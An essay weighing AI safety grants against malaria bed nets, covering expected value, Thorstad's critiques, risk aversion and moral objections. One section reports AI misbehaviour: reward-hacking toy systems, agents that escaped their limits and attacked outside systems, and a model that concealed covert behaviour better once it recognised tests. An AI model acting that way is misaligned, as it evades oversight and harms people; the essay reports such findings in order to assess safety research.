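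### Why the share removed matters more than the date

The expected good from AI spending is proportional to the chance that transformative AI arrives, so if that chance is a tenth of what the donor thought, the money has to remove ten times as large a share of the risk to do the same expected good. Forecasters disagree a lot about the chance of arrival, but the estimates of a donor who puts it at 80% by 2035 and one who puts it at 10% differ only by a factor of eight if their other assumptions match. The expected good is also proportional to the share of the risk that the money removes, which no trial has measured. Well-informed people could reasonably think that $1 billion would remove 1/100 of the risk or 1/100,000, a difference of a factor of 1,000, and the money could even increase the risk.

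In *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated what it would cost to save present lives through AI safety. He started with Toby Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century and a guess by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would cut that risk by 1%. He assumed the spending would last thirty years, for a total of $3 billion. Removing 1% of a 10% risk to eight billion people would save an expected eight million lives, at $375 each. Malaria nets cost $4,500 per life saved at the time, so AI safety looked twelve times as cost-effective.

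Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 1% figure. 80,000 Hours did not make clear whether it meant 1% of the risk or a whole percentage point, and the second reading lowers the cost to $37.50 a life. Lifland used the first, more cautious reading, which implies that $1 billion removes about 1/300 of the risk. That is seven times what AI spending needs to match nets for the donor facing a 5% risk, but about 30% less than it needs for the donor facing a 0.5% risk. So if 80,000 Hours guessed well, the better option depends on the AI timeline. If the true share is a tenth of the guess, nets are better for both donors.

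Some people involved in funding AI work doubted the guess. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI grants at Open Philanthropy, thought that with the grants actually available, AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had assumed. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for many of those grants, wrote that an advantage of 4 to 20 times without counting future people didn't seem like "a slam dunk". Lifland concluded that, counting only people alive today, AI safety and global health were too close to rank with such rough numbers. He thought a donor probably has to care about future people as well to put AI safety clearly first.

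Another of Lifland's figures shows how a guess can come to be treated as evidence. A researcher had proposed a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point cut in existential risk, which works out at $125 to $1,250 a life. A commenter pointed out that the fund's willingness to pay that price doesn't show that anyone can deliver the cut for it. The researcher replied that the number could still be right, but that it came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking and a few days of worse thinking, whereas analysts had put years into GiveWell's estimates.

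Reducing risk also gets more expensive as a field grows. Another commenter calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if it cost less than $234 billion. (At $5,000 a life and today's population, the threshold is about $415 billion.) The commenter thought the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, but the next might cost more than $100 billion. Many people assume that each doubling of total spending removes about the same amount of risk. If so, a dollar added after $10 billion has been spent does a tenth as much good as one added after $1 billion. The best early grants may have done much more good per dollar than bed nets, but a donor today has to compare nets with the next grant.

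### The case from government cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the most careful argument that does not count people in the far future. They use the tests the United States already applies to road safety and pollution rules to assess whether it should pay for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

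Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which together give at least a 17% risk, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. They expect their package of measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophes they consider would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the cut saves about 181,500 American lives on average. American agencies value a life at $7 million or more. At $7 million, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, which is well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

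This strongly supports more government spending, but it doesn't show that AI safety saves lives more cheaply than bed nets. The American government will pay millions of dollars to save a life, while a global health donor can save one for thousands. Counting people everywhere, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves about five million lives, so the package costs $80,000 per life. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, which would lower the cost to $16,000, still about three times that of nets.

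But AI safety is a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow it up to $10 billion, while most of the money goes to preparing for pandemics. If that $10 billion produced 0.04 of the 0.1 points, it would save two million lives at $5,000 each, the same cost per life as the nets. They also note that the best measures in the package will do much better than the average.

They defend the 0.1-point estimate by asking the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and they claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it probably is for the whole package, since 0.1 points is only about a twentieth of the risk they start with. But the estimate is a judgement, and the reader has to make a separate one for the AI part.

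### Thorstad's objections

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. He accepts his opponents' ethics, including the view that more good lives make the world better, but objects to their mathematics. He begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% a century, that equals the value of only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last much longer than that.

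If someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries unchanged, the gain is *f* × *v*, which can never exceed the value of one century. The gain is the same whether the starting risk is 20% or 2%. A high risk in every century means that anyone saved now leaves fewer descendants, which weakens the case for spending more that people who think the risk is very high usually make.

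Thorstad argues that the best way out is the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Carl Sagan described this period as a stage that civilisations survive only if they learn to control their own technology. Under Thorstad's formula, the hypothesis gives a large gain from reducing risk only if the danger ends soon and the risk then falls very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period, and someone removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% a century, the gain is worth about 160 centuries of human life. If the risk drops only to 1%, the gain is about 1.6 centuries. If it drops to 0.01% but the danger lasts fifty centuries, the gain is about a tenth of a century. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably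 false.

Thorstad's upper limit matters a great deal to a donor who justifies AI grants by the trillions of people who might live later, but it has little effect on the present-lives calculation. The limit is the value of one century of human life, which includes billions of lives. That is far more than the 200,000 lives that $1 billion of AI safety work has to save.

The same is true of most of the errors Thorstad identifies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which *Ethics* published in revised form as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024). The first is to talk about risk over the whole future when people can affect risk only in their own time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, since 10 million billion people could live on Earth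 over the next billion years. Thorstad replies that even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million in every century. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15–20%.

Thorstad also criticises estimates that ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that if spending $250 billion on biosecurity removed 1% of the risk from pandemics, it would save future years of life for between 13 cents and $1,600 each. Thorstad reruns their three models with a 20% total risk of catastrophe per century, because people who survive a pandemic can still die in another catastrophe. He also assumes that the money lowers the risk only in this century. The cost rises to between $250 and $3.1 million per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best health programmes.

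Finally, he argues that people may have too few children to sustain the populations these scenarios assume. Bostrom's scenario assumes a steady population of one billion, and others assume ten billion, but in most rich countries women now have fewer than two children on average. If fertility worldwide settles at around 1.7 children per woman, demographers project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

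Someone who counts only people alive now can accept nearly all of this, because their case doesn't depend on future births and other dangers matter much less over a single lifetime. At Thorstad's 20% a century, a person with forty years left would lose about 4% of those years on average to other catastrophes. The warning about periods still applies, because Lifland multiplied a risk spread over a century by everyone alive today, many of whom will die of other causes before the century ends.

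*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a separate paper by Thorstad, contains his most relevant objection. The hypothesis is that AI able to improve itself would quickly become vastly more intelligent than any person. Thorstad argues that its defenders assume growth that other fields give little reason to expect. Good ideas become harder to find as a subject matures, one slow step such as making chips can delay everything else, and steady gains in performance have often required exponentially growing resources. If he is right, AI will grow more powerful gradually, and people will have time to notice failures and fix them.

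Slow AI progress lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, which is part of the formula even when nobody counts future people. If it cuts that chance from 10% to 1%, a donor who is evenly split on whether transformative AI will arrive needs the money to remove 1/200 of the risk instead of 1/2,000. Supporters of AI safety can answer that a catastrophe doesn't require sudden superintelligence, since companies and governments might hand control to flawed systems over several years. Slow progress may also make safety money more effective, because researchers can learn from each failure.

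### Why the best-looking estimate is probably too high

A donor who picks the grant with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, because an estimate can come out highest partly through luck. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as estimates get rougher. If 100 grants are all as good as bed nets, and an evaluator's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the best-looking grant will seem about 16 times as good as bed nets. If the errors were typically 20%, it would seem about 1.6 times as good.

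The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the donor would have expected before seeing it. If an evaluator estimates that a grant is *E* times as good as the average one, a simple correction is

corrected estimate = *E*^*w*, where *w* = *a*² / (*a*² + *e*²).

*a* is the logarithm of the factor by which grants typically differ, and *e* is the logarithm of the evaluator's typical error. If grants typically differ by a factor of three and AI estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, *w* is about 0.19, and Lifland's twelvefold advantage shrinks to about 1.6 times. An estimated hundredfold advantage shrinks to a little over twofold. If the evaluator's errors were only twofold, the hundredfold estimate would shrink to about 27 times.

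Supporters of AI safety can reasonably object to the factor of three. They think some causes are hundreds of times better than others, and anyone who starts with that belief should shrink the estimates less. If grants typically differ by a factor of 100, the twelvefold advantage falls only to about sevenfold. The correction therefore can't show that nets are better. But a donor who chose AI because it had the largest number in a table should expect the true number to be smaller, and by a larger proportion than a donor who chose nets for the same reason. GiveWell already makes some corrections of this kind, such as the 70% cut to the income benefits of nets.

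### Bets that will probably achieve nothing

If $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by the break-even amount, there is a 99.998% chance that it doesn't prevent extinction. Spending it on bed nets would almost certainly save a great many children. The two options have the same expected value, but many people would choose the nets, and some philosophers think that preference is rational.

One simple way to represent it is to square the probability of success. A 2.4-in-100,000 chance of saving 8.3 billion people is then worth about five lives, compared with roughly 200,000 for the nets. This would rule out almost any spending on AI safety, and many ordinary precautions too. Squaring also gives odd results for nets. Someone who gives $50 has about a 1% chance of saving a child, so the gift is worth a ten-thousandth of a life. By this measure, a hundred people who each gave $50 would together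 do a hundredth as much good as one person who gave $5,000, though they would buy the same number of nets.

Rethink Priorities has modelled less extreme attitudes to risk. It invented twelve projects that each spend $100 million on reducing existential risk, and assigned each one a chance of having any effect, a chance that the effect is good, and an effect size. It counted everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, which favours these projects more than counting only people alive today. The table shows five of the projects.

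| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that the effect is good | Expected cut in risk per $1 billion | Years of healthy life per $1,000 | If the donor slightly dislikes failing or doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 2 in 100,000 | 13 | Worse than giving nothing |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 8 in 100,000 | 88 | Worse than giving nothing |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 16 in 100,000 | 188 | Still worthwhile |
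| 7 | 90% | 90% | 72 in 100,000 | 844 | Still worthwhile |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 69 in 100,000 | 806 | Worse than giving nothing |
| Malaria nets | – | – | – | 19 | Still worthwhile |

For a donor who cares only about the average result, nets beat project 1 but lose to the others. Project 3 does about 5 times as much good as nets, and project 7 about 44 times as much. A donor with even a slight dislike of making no difference or doing harm would instead favor nets over every project with a 45% chance of backfiring, including project 9, which on average does more than forty times as much good as nets. Other donors are averse to uncertainty about whether their money raises or lowers the risk. At the stronger level of this aversion that the researchers tested, only two of the nine projects they considered at all plausible still beat nets.

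Another kind of risk aversion concerns the state of the world instead of the donor's own record. Someone who most wants to avoid terrible outcomes should value AI safety more, because extinction is about the worst outcome possible. This seems a better reason for caution, since the people a catastrophe would kill have no stake in whether a particular donor's money made the difference. In Rethink Priorities' models, this attitude raises the value of reducing catastrophic risk, but bed nets still come close in value to several of the more plausible projects.

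The researchers acknowledge that some of their assumptions favour their hypothetical projects. They assume that every project is beneficial on average, and that a project that backfires does no more harm than the good it would have done if it had succeeded. They also assume that even a cautious $100 million project has a 20% chance of changing the level of risk, which seems high.

### Whether safety money could make things worse

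A donor can't assume that safety money helps. In the discussion of his post, Lifland doubted whether past work on AI safety, apart from recruiting people to the field, had done more good than harm. The main worry is that such work makes AI more useful, which attracts customers and investors and so speeds up AI development. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, which later made chatbots pleasant enough for hundreds of millions of people to use. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, which later started the chatbot race.

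Nobody knows how much later those developments would have come without the money, but the formula can include the possibility that a grant adds risk. Suppose a grant has a 55% chance of removing some share of the risk and a 45% chance of adding half as much. Its average effect is 0.55 − 0.225, or about a third of the share it removes when it works. If the grant could add as much risk as it could remove, the average effect would be only a tenth of that share. A project that seemed five times as cost-effective as nets before this correction would then be less cost-effective than nets.

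Donors can lower the chance of backfiring by funding work such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and advising regulators, which does less to improve a company's product than making its models more obedient. Even for donors who count only people alive today, though, delaying AI can do harm. If AI is likely to go well, its earlier arrival would bring new medicines to people who would otherwise die waiting.

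### Evidence that AI safety grants reduce risk

A safety grant has to fund useful research, the research has to produce a method that works, AI companies have to adopt the method, and its use has to make a catastrophe less likely. Donors can observe every step except the last, and they can't learn much about that one even by waiting, because if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, people will survive nine times out of ten even if the grants do nothing.

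The evidence on the steps before that is mixed. Researchers have demonstrated the underlying problem in small systems. Shulman and Thornley describe a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a robot hand that fooled human judges by exploiting the camera angle. Another program, trained to reach a coin at the right end of a video game level, kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. In 2026 AI companies reported that some of their own agents had broken out of their limits and attacked outside systems, so the concern no longer depends on toy examples.

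Safety training can reduce bad behaviour that researchers know how to test for. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, trained a model to think through rules against covert behaviour before acting. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model had also become better at recognising that it was being tested, which may explain part of the drop. The result is good evidence that this training changes how models behave in tests, but much weaker evidence about a more capable system that has a reason to hide its actions.

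Grants have also built up outside groups, such as Redwood Research, that AI companies now turn to for investigations. Without outside funding, fewer people would probably be able to do this work. However, Berger was disappointed with the returns on some of Open Philanthropy's earlier safety grants.

None of these results measures the share of the risk removed, so a donor has to estimate it. Suppose $1 billion of research has a 30% chance of producing a useful method, companies have a 30% chance of adopting it, and the method removes 1% of the risk. The average share removed is 0.09%, or about 1/1,100. For a donor who thinks the risk is 5%, the research would then save more lives on average than spending the same money on nets. If both chances are 15%, the share falls to about 1/4,400 and nets would save more. I doubt two careful people would agree on these inputs to within a factor of two.

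The best argument that $1 billion would remove a large enough share of the risk is based on the size of the field. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants came to $157 million in 2025, so $1 billion would pay for more than six years of grants at that rate. If six years of that work couldn't remove even 1/2,000 of the risk, the field would be close to useless, which many people find hard to believe. That intuition is reasonable for someone who already thinks the risk is around 5%, but it gives less support to someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and so needs the money to remove 1/200 of it. It also assumes that the money does more good than harm.

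## Whether present deaths may be weighed against uncertain futures

Two people could agree on every number in a comparison of nets with AI safety and still disagree about where the money should go, because one of them thinks it is wrong to let children die for the sake of a better average. That objection usually combines four claims:

1. People alive now count for more than people who may never exist.
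2. Rescuing people who will almost certainly benefit comes before a small chance of rescuing more.
3. Tiny reductions in risk can't outweigh a death, however many people receive them.
4. The poorest people have a claim of justice on the rich, and a forecast doesn't cancel it.

Someone can hold any one of these without the others, so it helps to test them all on the same choice. A donor has $1 million. Spending it on nets for a district in Uganda would protect about 30,000 children under five for about two years (not counting those whom other funders would have covered anyway) and, at $5,000 a life, avert about 200 deaths. Suppose that spending it on AI safety instead would cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 20 million. On average, that would save about 400 of the 8.3 billion people alive, though there is a 99.999995% chance that it would save nobody. The AI figure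 is invented, and nobody knows whether a real grant would do so well. With that figure, the AI grant saves twice as many lives on average as the nets, so a donor who still picks the nets needs a moral reason.

### The case for strong longtermism

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, argued in a 1972 essay that distance is no excuse for letting someone suffer. If it is wrong to walk past a toddler drowning in a shallow pond, it is also wrong to ignore a child in danger on another continent. *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022) describes how William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, read the essay at eighteen and changed his life. MacAskill has since applied similar reasoning to time, arguing that if a broken bottle left in a forest cuts a walker, the injury is as bad in a hundred years as it would be tomorrow.

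Hilary Greaves and MacAskill go much further in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, arguing that in many decisions the option that does the most good is the one that most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. According to Curran (2025) in *Longtermism and aggregation*, they expect at least 100 trillion future people on very conservative assumptions, and think a quadrillion is a more reasonable estimate. With 100 trillion, the AI grant is worth five million future lives. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that donors have a duty to choose the long-term option when this much is at stake.

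With numbers that large, the quality of the grant hardly matters, because a grant that cut the risk by only one in 500 billion would still match the nets. Thorstad is objecting to this kind of calculation in his arguments about the expected size of the future.

Longtermists also hold weaker versions, in which the far future is one moral priority among several. Alice Crary, a fierce critic of the movement, notes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary 2023) that MacAskill defends the weaker version in his books for the public and the stronger one in his academic work. A donor can accept the weaker version and still give most of their money to bed nets.

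### Whether people alive now count for more

This claim has two versions. The first is that a person matters less simply because they will be born later. The broken bottle example answers this version well, and few critics defend it. The second, which philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, is that it matters how well people's lives go, but adding extra happy people to the world does not in itself make it better. Someone who holds this view can care about a child who will be born in 2040 anyway and still see no loss in a future that contains fewer people.

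The philosopher Kieran Setiya shows what follows if we reject neutrality about creating people. In *The New Moral Mathematics* (Setiya 2022), he supposes that humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of today's population, which means about eight trillion more people. A donor can either save a million lives today or reduce the chance of premature extinction by 0.0001 percentage points. By the utilitarian sum, reducing the risk saves eight million lives on average, so the donor should let the million die. If the donor counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the same reduction saves about 8,000 lives, and choosing it over saving a million would be absurd. Setiya thinks MacAskill's conclusions rest on contentious claims about the value of creating people.

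In the choice between the nets and the AI grant, neutrality reduces the value of the grant from five million lives to 400. That is still twice as many as the nets save, and all of those people are alive today, some of them in the Ugandan district. So neutrality is a good reply to strong longtermism, but it does not address the fear that AI will kill the present population.

Neutrality about adding extra people may not defeat longtermism. MacAskill argues that some long-term work, including making AI safe, would improve the lives of people who will exist whatever we do. A badly designed AI could leave humanity alive but make the next thousand years miserable, and someone neutral about extra people would have strong reason to prevent that.

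Counting only total wellbeing can even weaken the case against an AI catastrophe. Torres (2023), a former longtermist and now a prominent critic of the movement, points out that "human extinction" covers several outcomes, including one in which intelligent machines replace us. Torres cites the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who thought that outcome would be very good and hoped to help bring it about. A donor who values happy minds of any kind could conclude that a world of flourishing machines makes up for eight billion deaths. Caring about the people now alive gives a donor a firmer reason to fund AI safety, because it rules out that conclusion.

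Crary thinks the debate about neutrality is empty because she denies that anyone can judge the value of adding people from a detached standpoint. If she is right, the longtermist argument from trillions of future people fails, but so does GiveWell's method of comparing programmes by the good they do.

### Whether a near-certain rescue comes first

In his Project Syndicate column *The Hinge of History* (Singer 2021), Singer warns that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern can make today's problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves our odds of survival. The title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. Singer advises reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help present and near-future people. He thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education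 is as likely to improve humanity's prospects as almost anything else, and will do good even if this is not a critical time.

Singer gives no reason to think that schooling reduces the risk from AI as much as work aimed at that risk. It could hardly do so on a short timeline, since a two-year-old saved by a net in 2027 will be only ten in 2035. His point about short timelines being wrong is much better. If powerful AI doesn't arrive for fifty years, the nets will still have saved about 200 people, while most of today's AI safety research will probably be obsolete.

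MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit was wrong to say we are. A donor who moves money because of a short timeline relies on a stronger version of Parfit's claim, in which the decisive period is the next few years rather than the next few centuries.

Two years before his column, Singer gave a more practical reason for his doubts. In Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?* (2019), he called it excellent that some people wanted to give to AI safety, but thought large-scale investment wasn't worth it because other work had a better payoff. That view rests on an estimate of results, which new evidence about AI could change.

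Other critics worry that people could use small reductions in extinction risk to justify serious harm. Setiya points out that a strict utilitarian should kill a million people to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.0001%, if there were no other bad effects. Crary credits Torres with showing that longtermist reasoning could excuse the deaths of millions. These are strong reasons to keep rules against harming people, whatever the expected benefits of breaking them, but weaker reasons to fund bed nets over AI research. A donor who chooses AI research instead hasn't killed anyone, and Setiya accepts that effective altruists respect people's rights.

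The claim about near-certain rescue should therefore be tested with a case in which nobody does harm. The philosopher Emma Curran offers one in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city, and an engineering project would remove the danger. The same money could instead treat one man in another city who will otherwise die. The project saves 5,000 lives on average but has a 99.95% chance of saving nobody. Most people think a government should fund the project. Curran agrees that a moral theory which forbade this would be hard to accept, although her own argument against longtermism seems to imply such a theory.

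Curran suggests two ways to justify precautions that will probably never be needed. One is to judge a programme of protection as a whole. A country that builds flood defences in many towns can be confident of saving someone eventually, even if each wall will probably never hold back a flood. The other is to ask why the chance of success is low. Engineers know how to make buildings withstand earthquakes and are unsure only whether an earthquake will come. Curran argues that with the far future, we are unsure whether anything we do will have the intended effect.

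AI safety fits neither description well. Many grants bear on the same catastrophe, so a programme doesn't gain the near-certainty that comes from protecting many separate towns. Researchers also don't yet have a method they know would control a much more capable system, which makes AI more like the far future than an earthquake.

Even so, always choosing near-certain rescue would go too far. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and a perfect programme would remove that risk, the programme would still have a 95% chance of saving nobody. Yet refusing it to protect one district would be a terrible decision. A donor can reasonably favour the surer rescue when the alternative offers a one-in-20-million chance and nobody knows whether the remedy works. This preference gets harder to defend as the chance grows and the evidence improves.

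### Whether tiny reductions in risk can outweigh a death

Curran's main argument is about adding up small benefits. She imagines a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it, but that would make all the passengers late. Most people think the bystander must stop the train however many passengers it carries. One explanation is that nobody experiences the passengers' combined inconvenience. Each passenger would be only a little late, while the man would lose his life. Another is that even weighing the delays against his life disrespects him.

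Few people think different people's claims should never be added up. Many would save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, for example. Some philosophers therefore let smaller claims add up against a larger one only if they are "relevant" to it, meaning close enough in strength. Curran tests relevance by asking what a person may refuse to sacrifice for someone else. Someone who sees a child choking across a road must cross to help, despite a tiny chance of being killed by a car. By this test, a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a likely death.

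She applies this to a philanthropist who can fund either treatment for ten dying patients or AI security research. The research would cut the risk of death for each of a hundred million people from one in a million to five in ten million, saving 50 lives on average. Each patient can complain that they will die without help, whereas each of the hundred million can complain only about a very small risk, so the philanthropist should treat the patients.

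That comparison is based on how a decision changes each person's own prospects, called the *ex ante* view. The *ex post* view is based on the harms that people will actually suffer, whoever they turn out to be. If a hundred million people faced separate risks, the philanthropist could expect about 50 of them to die because the research wasn't funded. But an AI catastrophe would either happen and kill everyone in the group, or not happen and kill nobody. The philanthropist can be almost certain that choosing to treat the patients will cause no deaths, so Curran concludes that this view also favors treating them.

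Unlike neutrality, this objection doesn't depend on when the victims live. Curran deliberately gives future people the same claims as present people, and the hundred million in her example face the danger within their own lifetimes. So a supporter of AI safety can't answer it just by pointing out that a catastrophe would kill people alive today.

Buying the nets would cut each child's risk of dying over two years by about one in 150, while the AI grant would cut everyone else's risk by one in 20 million. People accept risks of one in 20 million without noticing, and nobody could justify refusing to save a child to avoid such a risk. By Curran's test, the claims on the AI side aren't relevant, so the donor should buy the nets.

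The strictest version of the view, which never allows people's claims to be added up, would also rule out funding the nets. In another of Curran's cases, a cheap pill would protect 100 million people from a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, saving 5,000 lives, but the same money could cure one man who already has it. Judged by each person's own prospects, the man's claim is the strongest, so he is cured and the 5,000 die. By the same reasoning, $1 million that could cure one dying patient shouldn't go to nets, because no child in the district stands to gain as much as the patient does, a conclusion no global health charity could accept. The problem goes away if relevant claims can be added up. A person may plausibly refuse to run a one-in-150 risk of death to save a stranger, so the children's claims are strong enough to count.

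Opponents of the view can also have the donor ask whether the harms are comparable before allowing for probability. Death by AI is then as bad as death from malaria, so all 8.3 billion claims count and the AI grant wins by 400 to 200. Curran replies with the example of a flight path that would save many travellers time but add a tiny risk that a plane falls on the only inhabitant of an island. If the size of the harm came first, death would always outweigh delay, and nobody could open the route, however small the risk. This is a good reply, but it shows only that one alternative is bad.

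A harder problem for the objection is that its force depends on how much spending is considered at once. About 130,000 grants like this one, or $130 billion, would cut everyone's risk by one in 150 if each worked as well as the first. Each person would then gain as much as a child gains from a net, so the objection would no longer distinguish the grants from nets. Later grants would probably achieve less, and philanthropists don't have that much money, but governments do. A minister deciding on a national programme can't dismiss each citizen's gain as trivial just because one donor's contribution to it would be.

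Curran wants a theory that requires saving the man on the track and also permits people to prevent catastrophes, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

### Statistical and identified lives

Much of the appeal of global health comes from imagining a particular child. An identified life is that of a particular person, such as the toddler in Singer's pond, while a statistical life is one that a programme will save on average, without anyone knowing whose. People will often spend far more to rescue a trapped miner than to prevent one death by making mines safer, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a bias or a proper response to someone in danger.

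Bed nets save statistical lives. Without nets, about 380 of the 30,000 young children would die because of malaria, and nobody knows which ones, even afterwards, because a child saved by a net looks the same as a child who would have lived anyway. So the argument that known people must come before statistical ones supports funding surgery for a patient in hospital, but it doesn't support preferring nets to AI safety.

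The two kinds of statistical life still differ. Curran describes a million people, exactly one of whom is certain to die of a disease unless all of them take a pill that causes nausea. Nobody can identify that person, and for each individual the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk, so nobody has a selfish reason to take the pill. Similarly, some of the children in the district will die without nets. The victims of an AI catastrophe could number in the billions, but they may turn out not to exist. This difference supports the health advocates' case better than a photograph of a child does.

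Identified lives do matter when a donor leaves a programme that has already started. A patient who depends on a donor's HIV drugs has a name and a medical record, and will probably die if the drugs stop. The donor also encouraged the patient and the clinic to rely on the money. Ending this support to pay for AI research is harder to justify than declining to fund the next bed-net campaign, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

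### What the rich owe the poorest

The argument from justice is about what people owe, not how much good their money could do. Someone who owes a neighbour $1,000 may not give the money to charity instead, even if the charity would do more good with it. If people in rich countries owe something to the poorest, perhaps because they gained from colonial rule or unfair trade, a forecast about AI doesn't excuse them from paying it.

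In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) argues that acting well sometimes means improving other people's welfare and sometimes means giving them what they are due, and that these aims can conflict. On her view, someone who rightly gives others what they are due hasn't produced a worse result by passing up a chance to do more good. She denies that there is a single quantity, "the most good", by which the two options can be compared.

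Crary's objections apply especially to longtermists, who give more weight to threats that could end humanity than to harms that fall mainly on the poor. Her main example is climate change, which is already killing and displacing people who did little to cause it. She also cites a 2013 thesis by the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future because people there are more productive and innovative. Beckstead later added a note denying that those lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally favour worse-off countries. Crary replies that he never withdrew the reasoning.

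However, Crary does not support moving the money back to bed nets. She thinks the movement's health work also treats symptoms and leaves in place the institutions that keep people poor. In her view, donors to clinics in Kampala and donors to a laboratory in California make a similar mistake, and the money should support movements for political change. Global health advocates who quote her against AI spending have to explain why her criticism doesn't also apply to nets.

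A more modest version of the claim is that the poorest people's lives should come first. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 1.3 billion people, so the AI grant would save about 65 people there on average, compared with 200 for the nets. A donor who gives those lives priority should choose the nets unless the AI grant works at least three times as well as the example assumes. This is a serious reason to favour health, and it is easy to miss when looking only at the grant's total of 400 lives.

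The case against moving this money is not a reason to ignore AI, because an AI catastrophe would kill the poor along with everyone else. People in Uganda also have almost no say in how fast American and Chinese companies build powerful systems, so they have a claim of justice against those companies, like a farmer whose land floods because other countries burned coal. That claim gives the companies and the governments that regulate them a duty to fund safety, but it does not justify taking the money from malaria programmes.

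Crary complains that wealthy donors shape public life with little democratic control, helped by tax exemptions that cost the public money. When the donors' fortunes also depend on AI companies, poor people lose aid because of a prediction made largely by people who profit when others believe it. Better forecasting wouldn't fully answer this complaint, because the complaint is partly about who gets to decide.

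### Splitting a budget among moral outlooks

A foundation that can't settle these questions still has to allocate its money. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several moral outlooks and spends each share on whatever that outlook values most, an approach known as worldview diversification. The table shows why a funder might prefer this to combining the outlooks into one calculation.

| Moral outlook | Value of the nets | Value of the AI grant | Better option |
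|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone alive today equally | 200 lives | 400 lives | AI grant |
| Count future people too, expecting 100 trillion | 200 lives, plus any descendants | 5 million lives | AI grant |
| Put sub-Saharan Africans first | 200 lives | 65 lives | Nets |
| Compare what each person stands to gain | 1 in 150 | 1 in 20 million | Nets |

Suppose a funder thinks there is only a 1% chance that strong longtermism is right. Multiplying five million lives by 1% still gives 50,000, so the AI grant would beat the nets by 250 to one because of an outlook the funder almost entirely rejects. The outlook with the biggest numbers dominates this kind of average. Some outlooks, such as the belief that the rich owe a debt to the poor, can't be included at all because they don't estimate lives. Giving each outlook a share of the money avoids both problems. If the donor splits the $1 million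 equally, the nets avert about 100 deaths and the AI grant cuts everyone's risk by one in 40 million.

Strong longtermists object that when a donor splits a budget, half the money does a tiny fraction of the good it could do. Even if the donor counts only people alive today, the split saves 300 lives on average instead of 400. Defenders can reply that the first dollars in a field usually do more than later ones, so a large foundation gives up less by splitting its budget than this example suggests. That reply is much weaker for someone with $1,000 to give, because a donation that small won't change the returns in either field.

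Splitting also produces inconsistent prices for saving a life. A longtermist team might approve a grant that saves present lives at $50,000 each, because it also counts future lives, while a health team rejects a programme that saves them at $20,000 each. Both teams might do better by their own standards if they traded, but it isn't clear what a longtermist team could offer a health team in exchange for money now.

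Global health advocates have a different complaint, that diversification guarantees GiveWell's programmes no fixed share of the money. The method doesn't rank the outlooks, but somebody still has to decide how large each share should be, and the funder can change the shares. Open Philanthropy did so in its 2023 review, which favoured putting additional money into catastrophic risks. Diversification did keep all the money from going to AI.

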